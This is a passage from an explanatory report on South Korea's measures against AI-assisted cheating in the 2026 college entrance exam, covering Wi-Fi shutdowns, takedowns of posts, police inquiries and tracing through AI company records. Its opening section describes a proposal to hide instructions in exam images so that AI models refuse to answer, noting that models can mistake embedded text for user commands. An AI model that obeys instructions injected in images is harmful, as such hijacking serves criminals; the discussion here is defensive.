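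By late November the government was considering a method that would depend less on the companies' consent. A second Edaily article, *“정답 알려주지 마”…수능 문제에 경고 넣자 AI가 보인 반응* (2026), reported on 24 November that from the 2027 exam onwards the papers might contain hidden instructions to disrupt AI attempts to solve the questions. AI models have a known weakness: they read everything in a picture and sometimes treat a sentence in it as a command from the user. A line telling the model not to give the answer might therefore make it refuse.

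The block would be printed on the exam paper itself, so it could work on any service, foreign or Korean, and even on a downloaded model. The government would not need a list of companies or an agreement with them. The exam authorities could also test the block on the main models in advance, which they cannot do with a company's promise.

But the instruction has to be clear enough for a hidden camera to capture, yet faint enough not to distract half a million candidates. A candidate could also photograph only part of the page, or tell the AI beforehand to ignore any instructions in the picture. AI companies are training their models to disregard commands hidden in documents and images, because criminals use the same trick to hijack them, so an instruction that works in November 2026 may fail on the models available a year later.

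The method would be more reliable if the companies helped. An agreed mark on every page could identify it as part of a live CSAT paper, and AI services that recognised the mark could refuse to answer during exam hours. This would make it much easier to tell an exam from homework, and nobody would have to hand over the questions in advance. But the government would again have to ask the same foreign companies for a rule that applies to one country's exam.

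## What network operators and social media platforms were asked to do

The government asked the three mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, to suspend Wi-Fi around the exam sites, and they did so for 24 hours. It also wanted social media and other sites to take down posts that explained how to cheat or where to buy the equipment. It made less progress with the platforms, which mostly applied their existing rules.

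### The request to the carriers

On the morning of 16 November, Prime Minister Han asked the science ministry to seriously consider cutting public Wi-Fi at every exam site during the exam. By the afternoon the ministry was discussing this with the carriers, according to 안 (2026), in *[AI 커닝 파장] 이통사, 수능시험장 와이파이 차단할 듯⋯"LTE·5G는 차단 어려워*. One industry source said the carriers would cooperate as far as they could. Another said they had received no official letter or instructions yet but could stop the service by, for example, cutting power to the routers.

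The carriers could not do this alone because central government, local authorities and regional education offices run some of the networks, including networks inside schools. The government therefore had to ask each operator separately. Bae, the science minister, said on the 17th that preparations for dealing with Wi-Fi were complete.

On 18 November, the science ministry asked operators to suspend Wi-Fi in the schools and within 100 metres of every exam site from 6 p.m. that day until 6 p.m. on exam day. *오늘 오후 6시부터 수능 시험장 인근 100m 공공 와이파이 제한* (홍, 2026) describes this as a recommendation to the carriers and public bodies, while *수능 시험장 100m 공공 와이파이 끈다…AI 커닝 차단* (이, 2026) calls it a request for cooperation. Neither describes an order, and the carriers seem not to have needed one.

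A ministry official told 홍 that the restrictions could start early because few people would miss the Wi-Fi that evening. Candidates visit their exam sites on the day before the CSAT, and most schools finish lessons early and keep outsiders away. The official added that most Wi-Fi in the affected areas was already restricted, although progress differed between carriers. 홍 published this at 5:27 p.m., about half an hour before the deadline.

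This request was much more precise than the one to the AI companies. The government named the carriers and set a distance, a start time and a finish time, so anyone with a phone could check outside a school whether the carriers had complied.

### How the operators switched off the Wi-Fi

*Wi-Fi blocked near test sites, only pencils allowed as gov't guards CSAT* (Jhoo, 2026) describes three methods the operators used. In most places, they remotely stopped the equipment from broadcasting the network's name, so phones could not see the network. In some places, they cut the line between the equipment and the internet. They had to switch off older equipment on site.

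Cutting the line or the power ends internet access through that equipment. Stopping the broadcast may be less effective. Nobody can connect if the operator disables the network along with its name, but if the operator only hides the name, a phone that has used the network before can often still join because it has saved the name. Jhoo does not say which the operators did.

The shutdown also left out private networks. Jhoo notes that the operators could not block privately installed routers in bulk, or phones sharing their mobile connection with other devices. Bae had also mentioned pocket routers, which turn a mobile signal into Wi-Fi. In the question session transcribed by 안 and 서, he said the authorities could not fully block personal Wi-Fi and would check connection records instead.

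### Exam day

Reporters tested the shutdown during the exam. 나 and 고 (2026), in *[2027 수능] 시험장 주변 와이파이 차단…용산고 정문 앞에선 접속돼*, could still connect to public Wi-Fi near some test sites, including at the front gate of Yongsan High School in Seoul, although the connection was unstable. Cafés near the sites also had their own Wi-Fi.

The signal at the gate may have come from a router that an operator missed, or one whose name the operator had only hidden. It may also have come from a hotspot more than 100 metres away, which would fit the poor connection. The signal would probably be even weaker inside a classroom, so the finding shows that the shutdown had gaps but not that candidates could use them.

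The operators restored service that evening. Edaily's *수능 시험장 와이파이 차단 종료…24시간 만에 정상화* (2026) reported at 6:25 p.m. that the suspension had ended after 24 hours and that nothing unusual had happened during it. This describes how the operation ran and does not show that the shutdown prevented any cheating.

Its direct effect was probably small, since a candidate who had hidden a phone would normally have mobile data as well. It may have helped more by making the remaining signals easier to notice. Supervisors were recording Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals at the sites, as 손 reported, and a phone acting as a private hotspot would stand out more when the official networks were not transmitting. How much this helped is unknown.

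### Why mobile data kept working

Turning off Wi-Fi left mobile data (LTE or 5G) working, because mobile data goes through the carriers' base stations, which may be several streets away. Most phones switch to it automatically when they lose Wi-Fi.

Critics raised this objection as soon as the government announced the plan. *수능 스마트기기 전면 차단...정부 'AI 커닝' 종합대책 착수, '늑장조치' 비판* (정, 김 and colleagues, 2026) reported on 16 November that critics doubted the shutdown would achieve much while phones could still use LTE and 5G. It also reported criticism that the government had acted late, after several AI cheating cases in licensing exams.

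The carriers could in principle have switched off mobile service near the schools, but a base station covers an area rather than a single building. A carrier official told 안 that cutting service to a school alone was difficult in practice, and that nearby residents would suffer if the surrounding area lost its connection. Another said conditions differed so much between exam sites that it was hard to give one answer for all of them.

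Many large buildings have repeaters, which strengthen the mobile signal indoors, and switching these off would affect fewer neighbours. But signals from nearby base stations would still reach the classrooms, as 홍 (2026) explained in *"수능장만 전파 차단 안 돼"…정부가 휴대폰 수거·사후 추적 선택한 이유*. Reception might be worse, but sending a single photo and receiving a short answer takes very little data.

Most of the 1,312 exam sites were in places where people live and work, so cutting mobile service around them would have affected homes, shops and clinics across the country for most of a working day.

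The government also needed the mobile network for its emergency text message, which could only expose a hidden phone that had a signal.

### Jamming and Article 29

A jammer, unlike a shutdown, requires no cooperation from the carriers. It transmits noise on the frequencies that phones use, so that a phone can no longer detect the base station's signal. But the noise passes through walls and windows just as a phone signal does, so a jammer strong enough to cover a whole school would probably affect the buildings next to it. Weaker jammers in each classroom would spill over less, but the government would have needed thousands of them, adjusted to each building.

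Article 29 of the Radio Waves Act makes narrow exceptions for jamming. They include counter-terrorism, according to 안, but an exam does not fit easily among them. Vice Education Minister Choi Eun-ok defended the strictness of the new checks on 17 November by arguing that an unfair CSAT would cause worse disruption than a disaster, but this comparison would not give the ministry a legal power it lacked.

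As 안 describes it, the article concerns jamming equipment. It would not obviously stop a carrier from turning off its own base station, but that would also cut off service to people living near the schools. The National Assembly could add exams to the list of exceptions before November 2027, but jamming would still cut off the same people.

Bae said on the 17th that blocking communications or radio signals was impossible with current technology. That is too strong if he meant jamming in general, because jammers exist and Korean law provides for their use. More accurately, the authorities had no practical way to block phones inside 1,312 exam sites without affecting people outside them.

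Radio detectors avoid most of these difficulties because they only receive signals and do not interfere with anyone's phone. 정 and colleagues reported that they were among the measures the government might introduce starting with the next CSAT.

### Posts about cheating

While the carriers prepared the shutdown, posts about AI cheating were spreading online. *수능 앞두고 SNS엔 'AI 컨닝법' 돌아…플랫폼 대응은* (박, 2026) reported that, on the day before the exam, posts about the kind of equipment linked to the tax accountant exam were easy to find, and some explained how to use it. X users had shared messages that appeared to come from a supplier's group chat, and searches on Naver and Google still turned up sellers.

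The publicity around the scandal probably contributed to this. Millions of people who had never thought about such equipment now knew that it existed and had apparently worked in a difficult exam. News reports also had to describe the cheating to some extent, which made it harder to inform the public without showing people how to cheat.

### What officials asked the platforms to remove

The Korean media regulator handles such complaints with the platforms, while a separate public commission decides whether individual posts are illegal. The two bodies discussed their response on 16 November. The next day an official at the regulator said it would look for posts that explained how to cheat or where to buy the equipment, and would ask the platforms to delete them. *정부, 'AI 커닝' 조장 게시물 삭제키로…긴급심의 활용* (서, 2026) adds that both bodies thought such posts were likely to be illegal.

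The usual procedure is slow. Someone reports a post, the commission reviews it, and if the members find it illegal, they tell the platform to act. According to 서, the commission considered 3,221 items at one meeting in 2022, and these had taken an average of 27 days from first report to decision. Two days before the CSAT, the regulator said the commission would use emergency and written reviews.

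Even under the faster procedure, the commission scheduled the matter for a meeting on 19 November, the day of the exam, which was too late for most purposes. According to 박, the meeting was to consider only listings that offered disguised cameras and wireless equipment explicitly for cheating in exams. Posts that described a method without selling anything were not on the agenda.

The scope was narrow because the commission had no specific standard for posts about AI cheating. An official told 박 that its members had to judge each post individually because some were news reports in the public interest. An advertisement for a cheating product is easier to judge than a description of how someone else cheated. Treating both alike might have removed more harmful posts, but it could also have removed reporting on the scandal.

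On 18 November, a day after Han and Bae announced global companies' cooperation, the same official said that the commission had not yet asked foreign technology companies to self-regulate posts about AI cheating. The commission had apparently taken no part in that agreement, which concerned records of AI use. It may have contacted some platforms on its own, but 박 and 서 name none that had received a request.

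### The platforms' own rules

Naver, YouTube and TikTok already had rules that could cover these posts, and 박 asked how they applied them.

| Platform | What the rules forbid | What happens to a post that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Information that encourages or helps people to commit crimes | Naver deletes it or restricts it in search results |
| YouTube | Content that explains how to cheat in academic work or exams | YouTube deletes it and informs the uploader; repeated violations can close a channel |
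| TikTok | Content that promotes crime or leads people to commit it | TikTok removes it after looking at its content and context |

YouTube's rule is the clearest of the three because it names academic cheating, and it also covers comments, live streams, video descriptions and links to other sites. The rules at Naver and TikTok depend more on whether cheating counts as a crime. Naver said posts explaining AI cheating could break its rule, whose usual examples include theft, fraud and hacking. The government has repeatedly warned that exam cheating can amount to obstruction of official duties, which makes Naver's interpretation easier to defend.

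YouTube can make exceptions for educational and documentary material, and the tax candidate's confession shows why it is hard to decide what qualifies. He published it on YouTube to admit an offence, but he also told viewers what equipment he had used and that it had worked.

None of the three companies told 박 how many posts it had removed. Naver said only that the time needed varied and that it acted as quickly as possible. 박 could still find sellers through Naver on the 18th, so Naver's monitoring had not caught everything. Any removals under these rules would have been the companies' own decisions, so they would not show that the companies had agreed to a government request.

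### What the police did

The police began a special crackdown on exam cheating on 16 November. It covered people who cheated, those who made, supplied or sold cheating equipment, and those who shared or advertised methods.

The next day, acting police chief Kim Jong-cheol said cyber units across the country were working around the clock to monitor posts. He said they were having some posts deleted or blocked and checking the facts behind the rest, with a full investigation where necessary. He did not say how many posts were deleted or name the platforms involved.

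Kim was answering a question about people who claimed online to have used AI in earlier CSATs. Deleting such posts does little to prevent cheating, unlike deleting advertisements, which may prevent a sale. It could also make the people who wrote the posts harder to find unless the police or the platform keep a copy.

By the afternoon of 17 November, police cyber units had opened preliminary inquiries into nine posts about cheating with smart devices, according to the Segye Ilbo's *“나도 AI로 커닝했다” 자백글...경찰, 작성자 전격 내사 착수* (2026). Seven were confessions, one announced an intention to cheat, and the police classed the remaining one as "other".

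A week later, police in Daegu were examining four confession posts, as 남 (2026) reported in *대구경찰, 'AI 부정행위' 온라인 자백글 4건 범죄 혐의 조사*. Some of these may have been among the original nine. The police were still establishing the facts, and any of the posters could have been joking or looking for attention. To find out, the police would first have to identify the person behind each account, then look for evidence that the person had cheated.

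## Tracing AI use after the exam from company records

To show after the exam that a candidate used AI in the CSAT, investigators first need a reason to suspect a particular person. They then need connection records showing that the person's phone or account was active, and conversation content showing what the person asked. Finally, they have to show that the candidate, not someone else, sent the questions during the exam. Korean bodies hold most of this evidence, but a foreign AI company usually holds the conversation content.

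### Where suspicions come from

Tips are the simplest source. The education ministry's reporting centre received 306 reports in about a week, according to *포상금 1억원 내걸자... 수능 부정행위 신고 일주일 만에 306건* (김, 2026). The largest group, 128 reports, concerned public online posts that shared cheating methods. Those reports often did not identify a particular candidate.

On 23 November the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission offered the reward Lee had suggested. The Korea Times' *Seoul to offer up to $370,000 for reporting college entrance exam cheating* (2026) gives the amount as 100 million won for each confirmed case, with a maximum of 500 million won, and the deadline for reports as 19 January. People who confess and report their accomplices can receive the full reward and a lighter penalty. This could work well against a group, but a candidate who used only a chatbot has no accomplice to report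 them. In that case, the most likely informant is a friend who heard about it or the person who sold the camera.

Investigators can also start from an unusual score, and the official results on 11 December will give them every candidate's marks. The tax accountant exam shows that suspicion based on a score can be right. But investigators can't tell from a high score alone whether a candidate cheated. A man with full marks in the 2026 law school admission test also faced online accusations of using AI. He denied them completely and offered to solve the CSAT Korean paper in a live broadcast once it was public, as 임 (2026) reported in *'AI 부정행위' 불안 속 수능*. He has since died, and the police investigation of the allegation was still under way on 23 November.

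The government's newest source is the wireless signals at the exam sites. Han said on 20 November that dedicated proctors had recorded suspicious Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, and that the government would analyse them and refer suspected cheating to investigators (iNews24, 2026, *끝이 아니다…한성숙 "수능 의심되는 신호 다 기록해놨다"*). She did not say how many signals they had recorded.

The idea makes sense because a hidden camera often connects to its phone by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A log may include the name a device broadcasts, its hardware address and its signal strength. However, many phones change their hardware address regularly to protect privacy, and signals pass through walls. *통신 끄고 0.1초 만에 전송…전파·반도체 탐지기도 속수무책인 이유* (윤, 2026) describes the same difficulty with radio detectors. Many cheap detectors, priced at 100,000 to 200,000 won, simply sound an alarm above a certain signal strength. At high sensitivity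 they pick up passers-by and cars outside the building, but lowering the sensitivity can make them miss the device in the room. Someone in the detector industry told 윤 that searching candidates over every stray signal would make it impossible to run the exam.

Analysts working after the exam have more time than a proctor and can compare readings from several rooms. But a signal recorded near a classroom at 9:15 could still have come from a candidate's pocket, a teacher's earphones or a flat across the road.

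### From a suspicion to a person

The exam authorities have the seating plans, so they can narrow the source of a signal to the candidates in one room without asking any company. They can then question the two proctors and look at the candidates' papers. Even if the signal was strong in only one room, they may be left with a couple of dozen candidates, most or all of whom did nothing wrong.

If someone confesses online, the police need the platform's help to identify the account's owner. A Korean platform has to comply with a Korean court's order. X and YouTube are foreign services, so the police may have the same difficulty with them as they do later with the AI company.

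The AI companies had agreed to help only once the authorities had identified a suspect, so their records are more useful for confirming suspected cheating than for detecting it.

### Connection records

On 17 November the government planned to combine the carriers' usage records, Wi-Fi access logs and the AI companies' usage records (채, 2026, *정부 "그 기록까지 뒤져서 AI 커닝 끝까지 추적"*). The carriers' records are the easiest to obtain because the carriers are Korean companies.

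The two main types of evidence are connection records and conversations with an AI. Newsis reports that investigators can obtain the records under their own powers but need a court warrant for the conversations. The education ministry can obtain neither itself, so it has to refer a case to the police first. Even for carriers' records, the Protection of Communications Secrets Act has long required the police to get a court's permission and to explain why they need the records and how the subscriber is connected to the case.

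Connection records contain the time of a communication and the other party's number, but not the content of a phone call or a question typed into an AI service, according to the Financial News report *부정행위 끝까지 추적… 입증 한계·AI 기업 협조가 변수* (2026). Base station data can place a phone near a school, but not at a particular desk.

These records are more informative for a CSAT candidate than for most people, because a candidate's phone should be off or at home during the exam. Regular bursts of data from a phone near the school, starting soon after 8:40, would need an explanation. A phone left on in a bag could produce them by automatically fetching messages and updates, in which case the candidate has broken the rule on devices but may not have cheated with AI.

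A careful cheater can also use a phone registered to someone else. The Financial News points out that the subscriber may then not be the person who used the phone, and that use is even harder to prove if the candidate gets rid of the device after the exam.

Wi-Fi logs are less dependable. Schools and carriers can supply logs for their own networks, but they had switched off most of those networks during the exam. What a pocket router or phone hotspot records depends on how its maker designed it, and the police may need the device itself to read the log.

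### Getting the conversation

The police may not need the AI company if they have the candidate's phone. The app may still show the conversation, including the pictures and the times, and the camera may have kept copies of the pictures. A warrant to search the phone is a domestic matter, even if the AI service runs from California. In the tax accountant exam case, the police set out to analyse the devices the man had handed in and to establish his exact method and any accomplices (강, 2026, *경찰, 'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석 합격자 수사…전자기기 분석*).

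The company's records matter more when the phone is missing or the user has deleted the conversation. They may include the questions, answers and log-in times, depending on how long the company keeps them.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish their retention rules on their websites. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally removed a conversation from their systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Google kept conversations with its Gemini assistant for 18 months unless the user chose another period or deleted them sooner. The companies may have revised these rules since, and the version in force on exam day applies.

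If the 30-day rule still applied and a candidate deleted a conversation on the evening of 19 November, the company's copy should be gone by about 19 December. That is only eight days after the official results and a month before the deadline for reward claims. Investigators would have much more time if the candidate deleted nothing. They can ask a company to preserve an account's data while they prepare the legal papers, but they have to know which account to name.

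All three companies also publish rules on government requests. As of late 2025, they required valid legal process before disclosing users' conversations and reserved the right to reject or narrow requests that were too broad. They made exceptions for life-threatening emergencies, but these would not cover cheating on an exam.

A Korean warrant is usually not enough to get the content of users' messages from an American company. US law generally stops communications providers from giving that content to a foreign government that asks for it directly, although how the law applies to chatbots is less settled. Korean officials usually go through South Korea's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. They send a request to the US Justice Department, which can ask an American judge for a warrant and pass on what the company produces. This often takes months.

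The same US law is less strict about subscriber details and log-in times, which a company may choose to give to a foreign authority. This fits the agreement as Bae described it, since a company could probably supply connection records and confirm AI use without handing over any questions. Such records could still be useful if, for example, they showed that an account in a candidate's name had received ten pictures before 10 a.m.

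The Financial News similarly says that the companies' offer to cooperate does not mean they will freely hand over a particular user's conversations. The scope of the cooperation and how the companies would supply data were not public. Chinese AI services were reportedly not among the partners, so a candidate who used one would be harder to trace. Candidates could have chosen such a service for that reason or because they already used it.

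An AI model that runs on the phone itself leaves no company record, so the police need the device. For now, a cheat who uses such a model gives up a lot of marks. 윤 reports that two of Google's small models for mobile devices, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, scored about 207 and 247 out of 450 on the November 2026 exam, while the best cloud models got full marks. A weak candidate might still gain from using E4B, but its score would not get anyone into a top medical school. If the phone connected to a larger model on a home computer, the carrier's data would show the connection, but there would again be no AI company to ask for records.

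### Linking the conversation to the candidate

Suppose the company supplies a conversation in which someone uploaded question 22 of the Korean paper at 9:15. The time is strong evidence that the upload came from an exam room, because almost nobody elsewhere should have had the question then. Investigators would still have to show who sent it.

An account in the candidate's name is some evidence that the candidate used it, but families share accounts and people borrow them. A matching phone number, a record placing the phone near the school, and a camera in the candidate's bag would each strengthen the case. If the candidate sent a picture to an accomplice outside who then uploaded it, the account would belong to the accomplice, and the police would have to find the link between the two.

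Investigators could also compare the AI's answers with the candidate's answer sheet. Matching correct answers are weak evidence of cheating, because the best models and the best candidates both get nearly everything right. Shared mistakes are more revealing, especially an odd wrong answer that few other candidates chose. A cheat who used a weaker free service would therefore be easier to identify than one who paid for a better model.

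The question booklet may also help. If a candidate answered the hardest mathematics questions correctly but the booklet shows no working, an investigator would have good reason to ask how. This would not prove much alone, because some people do a lot in their heads.

### Searching everyone's uploads

Under Lee's order to check every exam image uploaded during exam hours, the companies would start with the exam questions rather than a suspect. They would search all their users' uploads for matches and identify the accounts, which investigators could then try to connect with candidates. Unlike a targeted search, this could find a cheat whom nobody suspected.

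Matching exam questions against company records is easier after the exam than during it, because the exam authorities no longer have to share secret questions and the companies do not have to reply within seconds. But publication also complicates the matching, because the papers become public on exam day and teachers, journalists, parents and candidates then upload them for ordinary reasons. ZDNet Korea and The Korea Times both described people uploading them to test the models.

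An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the time of the upload. Nobody has published the real numbers, so all of these are assumptions:

- 100 of the roughly 540,000 candidates sent questions from the exam room to an AI service, each through a different account.
- After the papers became public, 5,000 candidates and 15,000 other people uploaded questions.
- The software recognises 90% of the accounts that uploaded real exam questions.
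- It also flags 500 accounts by mistake during the day because of similar questions in mock papers and study books. None belongs to a candidate, and 200 of the mistakes happen before the relevant paper is public.

| Accounts flagged | Search of the whole day | Search of uploads before each paper was public |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates cheating in the exam room | 90 | 90 |
| Candidates checking their answers afterwards | 4,500 | 0 |
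| Other people working through the papers | 13,500 | 0 |
| Mistaken matches | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 18,590 | 290 |
| Share held by candidates | 25% | 31% |
| Share held by cheats | 0.5% | 31% |

In the whole-day search, about a quarter of the flagged accounts belong to candidates, but only one in 200 belongs to a cheat. A candidate who went home and asked an AI to explain question 22 would look much like someone who had asked during the exam. Restricting the search to the time before each paper was public removes almost all of the innocent accounts, so Lee's limit to exam hours was an important part of the order. The limit would have to apply to each paper separately, because at 2 p.m. the morning's Korean paper could already be public while candidates were still sitting other papers.

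Under these assumptions, even the narrower search flags more innocent people than cheats. The proportion of cheats among those flagged depends heavily on how common cheating was. With 10 cheats instead of 100, the search would flag 209 accounts, of which 9, or about 4%, would belong to cheats.

Investigators could narrow the 290 accounts further by comparing the owners' names with the list of candidates. If 30 of the 90 cheats had borrowed someone else's account, the comparison would miss them and leave 60 accounts, all of which would deserve a close look. To make the comparison, either the companies would have to give Korean investigators the details of 200 people who had done nothing wrong, or the government would have to send foreign companies a list of more than half a million candidates. Both are hard to defend when the authorities don't suspect most of the people involved.

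Later statements left it unclear which kind of search the government meant. Yi reported that Lee told authorities on 20 November to work with AI companies to track down suspected cases, which is closer to the targeted approach. Two days later, 손 wrote that ministries would work with AI companies to investigate cases in which someone had uploaded the CSAT paper during exam hours. That could mean a search of all uploads or a check on people the police already suspected.

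### Whether the threat of tracing deters cheating

Lee expected people to be less likely to cheat if they knew that records remain, so the government's case for tracing does not depend on catching everyone. A candidate has a lot to lose and cannot know what a company has stored or whether a friend will claim the reward. Someone in the industry told the Financial News that preventing all cheating at the source was practically impossible, but that the plan to trace connection records would by itself discourage attempts.

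This is plausible, and issuing a warning takes little effort. It probably has the most effect on a nervous 18-year-old considering cheating with a camera for the first time. A more determined cheat may respond by borrowing a phone, deleting the conversation or choosing a service outside the agreement.

On 29 November, ten days after the CSAT and during a national crackdown, a man in his 20s allegedly used AI in an essay exam at Hanyang University in Seoul. The Korea Herald's *Seoul court issues arrest warrant for test-taker over AI-aided cheating* (2026) says he is accused of hiding a phone in a bathroom, sending it footage from a miniature camera and using AI apps to solve the question. The university had used metal and radio detectors, but according to 윤 they did not keep the camera out. The case shows that heavy publicity did not deter everyone, though it cannot show how many other people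 the warnings put off.

The threat will also deter fewer students if nobody is ever punished as a result. A conviction based on an AI company's records would be a much stronger warning than another announcement.

### What the investigations had found by early December

In 106 of the 111 cases involving electronic devices, the authorities established only that the candidate had one. In total, they detected 474 cases of cheating in the exam, 70% more than the year before, according to 김. Stricter checks would raise that number even if candidates behaved as they had in 2025, so the rise is poor evidence that cheating increased.

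The penalty also depends on whether a candidate used a device or only had one. In the question session that 안 and 서 transcribed, the vice education minister said that the proposed ten-year ban was for people who used a device. For possession alone, the government would settle the length of the ban with the National Assembly, up to ten years. Han said on 20 November that all cheats would have their results cancelled, and repeated her threat of criminal complaints over smart devices. Evidence from an AI company could therefore determine whether a candidate with a phone in their bag faces a short ban or a criminal case.

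The most serious known CSAT case was in Cheonan, a city south of Seoul. Police there booked a test taker in their 20s on suspicion of obstructing official duties by deception, for allegedly cheating with smart glasses at an exam site (정, 2026, *수능 시험장서 스마트안경 쓴 수험생, 경찰 입건*). On 20 November they were analysing the evidence, checking whether anyone had helped and considering an arrest warrant. The glasses could have sent pictures to an AI service or to a person, so an arrest would not by itself establish AI use.

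Three days later, Hong Seok-ki, the head of the National Office of Investigation, said the police were investigating four cases reported through emergency calls from exam sites (안, 2026, *경찰, 수능 스마트기기 부정행위 4건 본격 수사*). The Cheonan case is probably one of the four. The police were also checking 19 online posts in which people confessed to cheating or announced plans to cheat, up from nine on 17 November. The increase is hard to interpret because the scandal itself gave people a reason to write such posts, truthfully or not.

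The education ministry asked regional education offices to keep the November 2025 CSAT question papers and answer sheets until further notice, in case the police needed them for the investigation, according to 손. In one of the online confessions that iNews24 quoted, the writer claimed to have used AI in the 2024 exam and entered a medical school in the Seoul area.

Evidence from the November 2025 exam will be harder to find. Korean rules have long required carriers to keep internet connection logs for at least three months, so logs from that month may no longer exist. An AI conversation might still be in the user's account, but it would probably be gone if the user deleted it soon after the exam. Proctors' logs of suspicious signals are unlikely to help, because the dedicated signal checks were part of the new measures. The best evidence left may be the answer sheets and anything on a phone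 that the candidate still owns.

The two most developed AI cases involved other exams. The tax candidate had confessed and handed over his equipment. In the Hanyang case, a Seoul court issued a warrant for the man's arrest on 2 December, citing the seriousness of the crime and the risk that he would flee or destroy evidence. He reportedly also confessed to wrongdoing in essay exams at Sungkyunkwan and Gachon universities. The Korea Herald reported that police were analysing his phone to find out how the cheating worked.

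In all these cases, the known evidence came from confessions, online posts or devices held by police. 손, 안 and The Korea Herald do not mention any request to an AI company for a particular person's records, or any company supplying or refusing them. They also report no indictment over AI use in the CSAT.

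## From voluntary help to a legal duty to hand over records

On 19 November, no known South Korean law made AI companies report people who used their services to cheat in an exam. The government had only the companies' promise to help. The day before, it had said it would pursue a law to compel them, but no such bill appears in coverage up to 1 December.

### What the government could enforce on exam day

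A company can refuse a request. It can also break a voluntary promise, and usually risks only bad publicity unless the promise is part of a contract. A company that refuses to meet a legal obligation faces a penalty, such as a fine. Han and Bae mentioned neither a contract nor a penalty. Nobody had named the four companies, so one that changed its mind might not even have faced bad publicity.

The police could still seek evidence through the courts. A Korean AI company would have had to obey a warrant for a user's conversation, while an American one could have insisted that the police go through the treaty process.

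South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026, but it mainly deals with safety, transparency and high-risk uses. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendments proposed between 22 June and 3 August. Those described in the article covered subjects such as AI agents, training data and labels on AI-generated images, and none concerned exams.

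### The duty announced on 18 November

After the government met the ruling party, Lim Ki-geun, the minister for government policy coordination (Newsis gives his first name as Seong-geun), announced that AI companies would have to submit cases of illegal requests for answers to exam questions if the government asked for them. 한 reports that the two sides decided to put this into law. Lim himself was more cautious, saying the government would "actively review" and pursue legislation.

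Companies would have to hand over records when the government requests them, but would not have to report cheating on their own initiative. Lim did not say which part of the government could make the request. A law that let the education ministry, and not just the police, demand records would give the ministry a new power.

It is also unclear whether a "case" means a count of suspicious uploads, a list of accounts or whole conversations. The word "illegal" is a problem too, because a company cannot tell from an upload whether the sender was sitting the exam. The company would have to hand over everything that looked suspicious or rely on the authorities to name suspects.

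Lee wanted the duty to cover national qualification exams too, according to Newsis. His chief of staff, Lim Kwang-hyun, spoke only of "exam questions", which could mean any exam. *임광현 "AI 활용 부정행위, 응시 제한 10년 입법 추진* (문, 2026) reports that on 25 November Lim received a report on cheating in 844 exams run under government ministries. That is an average of more than two a day, although many probably share a date. A company could handle one exam a year with a few staff and a phone number for the police, but it would need a permanent system to handle 844.

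### Lee's wider demands after the exam

The companies had limited their promise to the November 2026 CSAT, but on 20 November, Yi reports, Lee told his aides to protect the fairness of all exams and assessments, public and private. His call that day for technology to detect and block cheating therefore also covered company hiring tests.

Two days later he wrote on X that concern had spread to university essay exams and school tests. 최 (2026), in *李 “시험 부정행위, 끝까지 책임 묻겠다…할 수 있는 조치부터 시행”*, quotes him as saying he would order a full revision of the legal basis for using technology to stop people from photographing exam papers and sending them out. Ministries would also review how they ran national qualification exams and other tests, and change laws where necessary. He said the government could not wait for a perfect plan.

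A law against photographing and sending exam papers would mainly affect carriers and the makers of phones and smart glasses, whereas the disclosure duty targets AI companies. Lee did not say whether he wanted to impose duties on manufacturers, allow jamming at exam sites or do both.

On the 25th his chief of staff, Lim Kwang-hyun, returned to AI services, asking officials to study prompts and watermarks on exam papers that would stop an AI from answering, and to look for ways to cooperate internationally. 문 reports no instruction about the disclosure duty, though Lim told officials to carry out Lee's existing measures quickly.

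Changing the exams is unlikely to remove the pressure on companies. The National Education Commission has proposed considering written answers in the CSAT, but experts interviewed for *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) said these would not prevent AI cheating, since AI can write essays too.

### What reached the National Assembly

No known bill would create the disclosure duty, so there is no bill number, sponsor, legal wording or penalty to report. A lawmaker may have filed one without press coverage, but the parties' public plans focused on punishing people who cheat.

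The proposal to ban cheaters from exams for up to ten years moved fastest. A person who cheats in the CSAT currently cannot take it the following year, while the ban for other national exams is five years. According to The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026), the government first wanted a three-year ban for the CSAT, before the ruling party's leader, Kim Min-seok, called on 17 November for a ban of up to ten years for all national exams. Lawmakers including Han Jeong-ae and Baek Seung-ah introduced bills for the CSAT, and the party's floor leader promised to pass the change during the current session (라, 2026, *한병도 "'AI 커닝 방지' 고등교육법 개정안, 정기국회 내 처리"*).

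On 30 November a subcommittee of the Assembly's Education Committee approved the amendment to the Higher Education Act. Starting with the November 2026 exam, it would cancel the results of anyone caught using AI to cheat and bar them from taking the exam for ten years (김, 2026, *수능 AI 부정행위 땐 ‘10년’ 응시 제한*). The amendment still needed approval from the full committee and the Assembly.

The amendment places no reported duty on AI companies. It apparently exempts people who only had a smart device with them, so company records could help determine who gets the ban. One objection to the ban is that punishing people under a law passed after the exam may be unconstitutional. Lee Hye-sook, an education ministry official, replied that clearly defining whom the law covers would considerably reduce that risk. Timing would be less of a problem for a disclosure duty, because it could require a company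 to produce old records without increasing anyone's punishment, but it could not recover records the company had already deleted.

The opposition People Power Party planned a separate special act. It would remove the option of a fine for cheating with electronic devices, leaving prison as the only penalty, and would also punish those who supply equipment or arrange the cheating (김, 2026, *국힘 "AI 시험 '부정행위 특별법' 추진⋯여러 방안 검토중"*). The published outline does not require AI companies to hand over records.

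One opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-hoon, came closer to proposing a legal duty. On 18 November he urged the government to ask Google and other companies to block answers during the exam, and said he would propose making cooperation with AI operators mandatory. He also planned an amendment to the Radio Waves Act to allow jamming in exam sites (박, 2026, *박정훈 “구글 등에 수능 시간 AI 문제 풀이 차단 요청해야”*). It is unclear whether "mandatory cooperation" would bind the companies or only oblige the government to approach them. His main concern was blocking, so the proposal may not cover records.

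The government may be able to make carriers keep internet logs for longer without going through the Assembly. The science ministry is considering extending the minimum period from three months to a year by amending an enforcement decree, according to *정부, 인터넷 로그기록 보관 1년 연장 검토* (정, 2026). Under the present minimum, carriers could delete exam-day logs around 19 February 2027. A longer period would help investigators who receive a late tip, but the logs would give them only connection records, not the content of conversations.

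### Whether the duty would bypass a warrant

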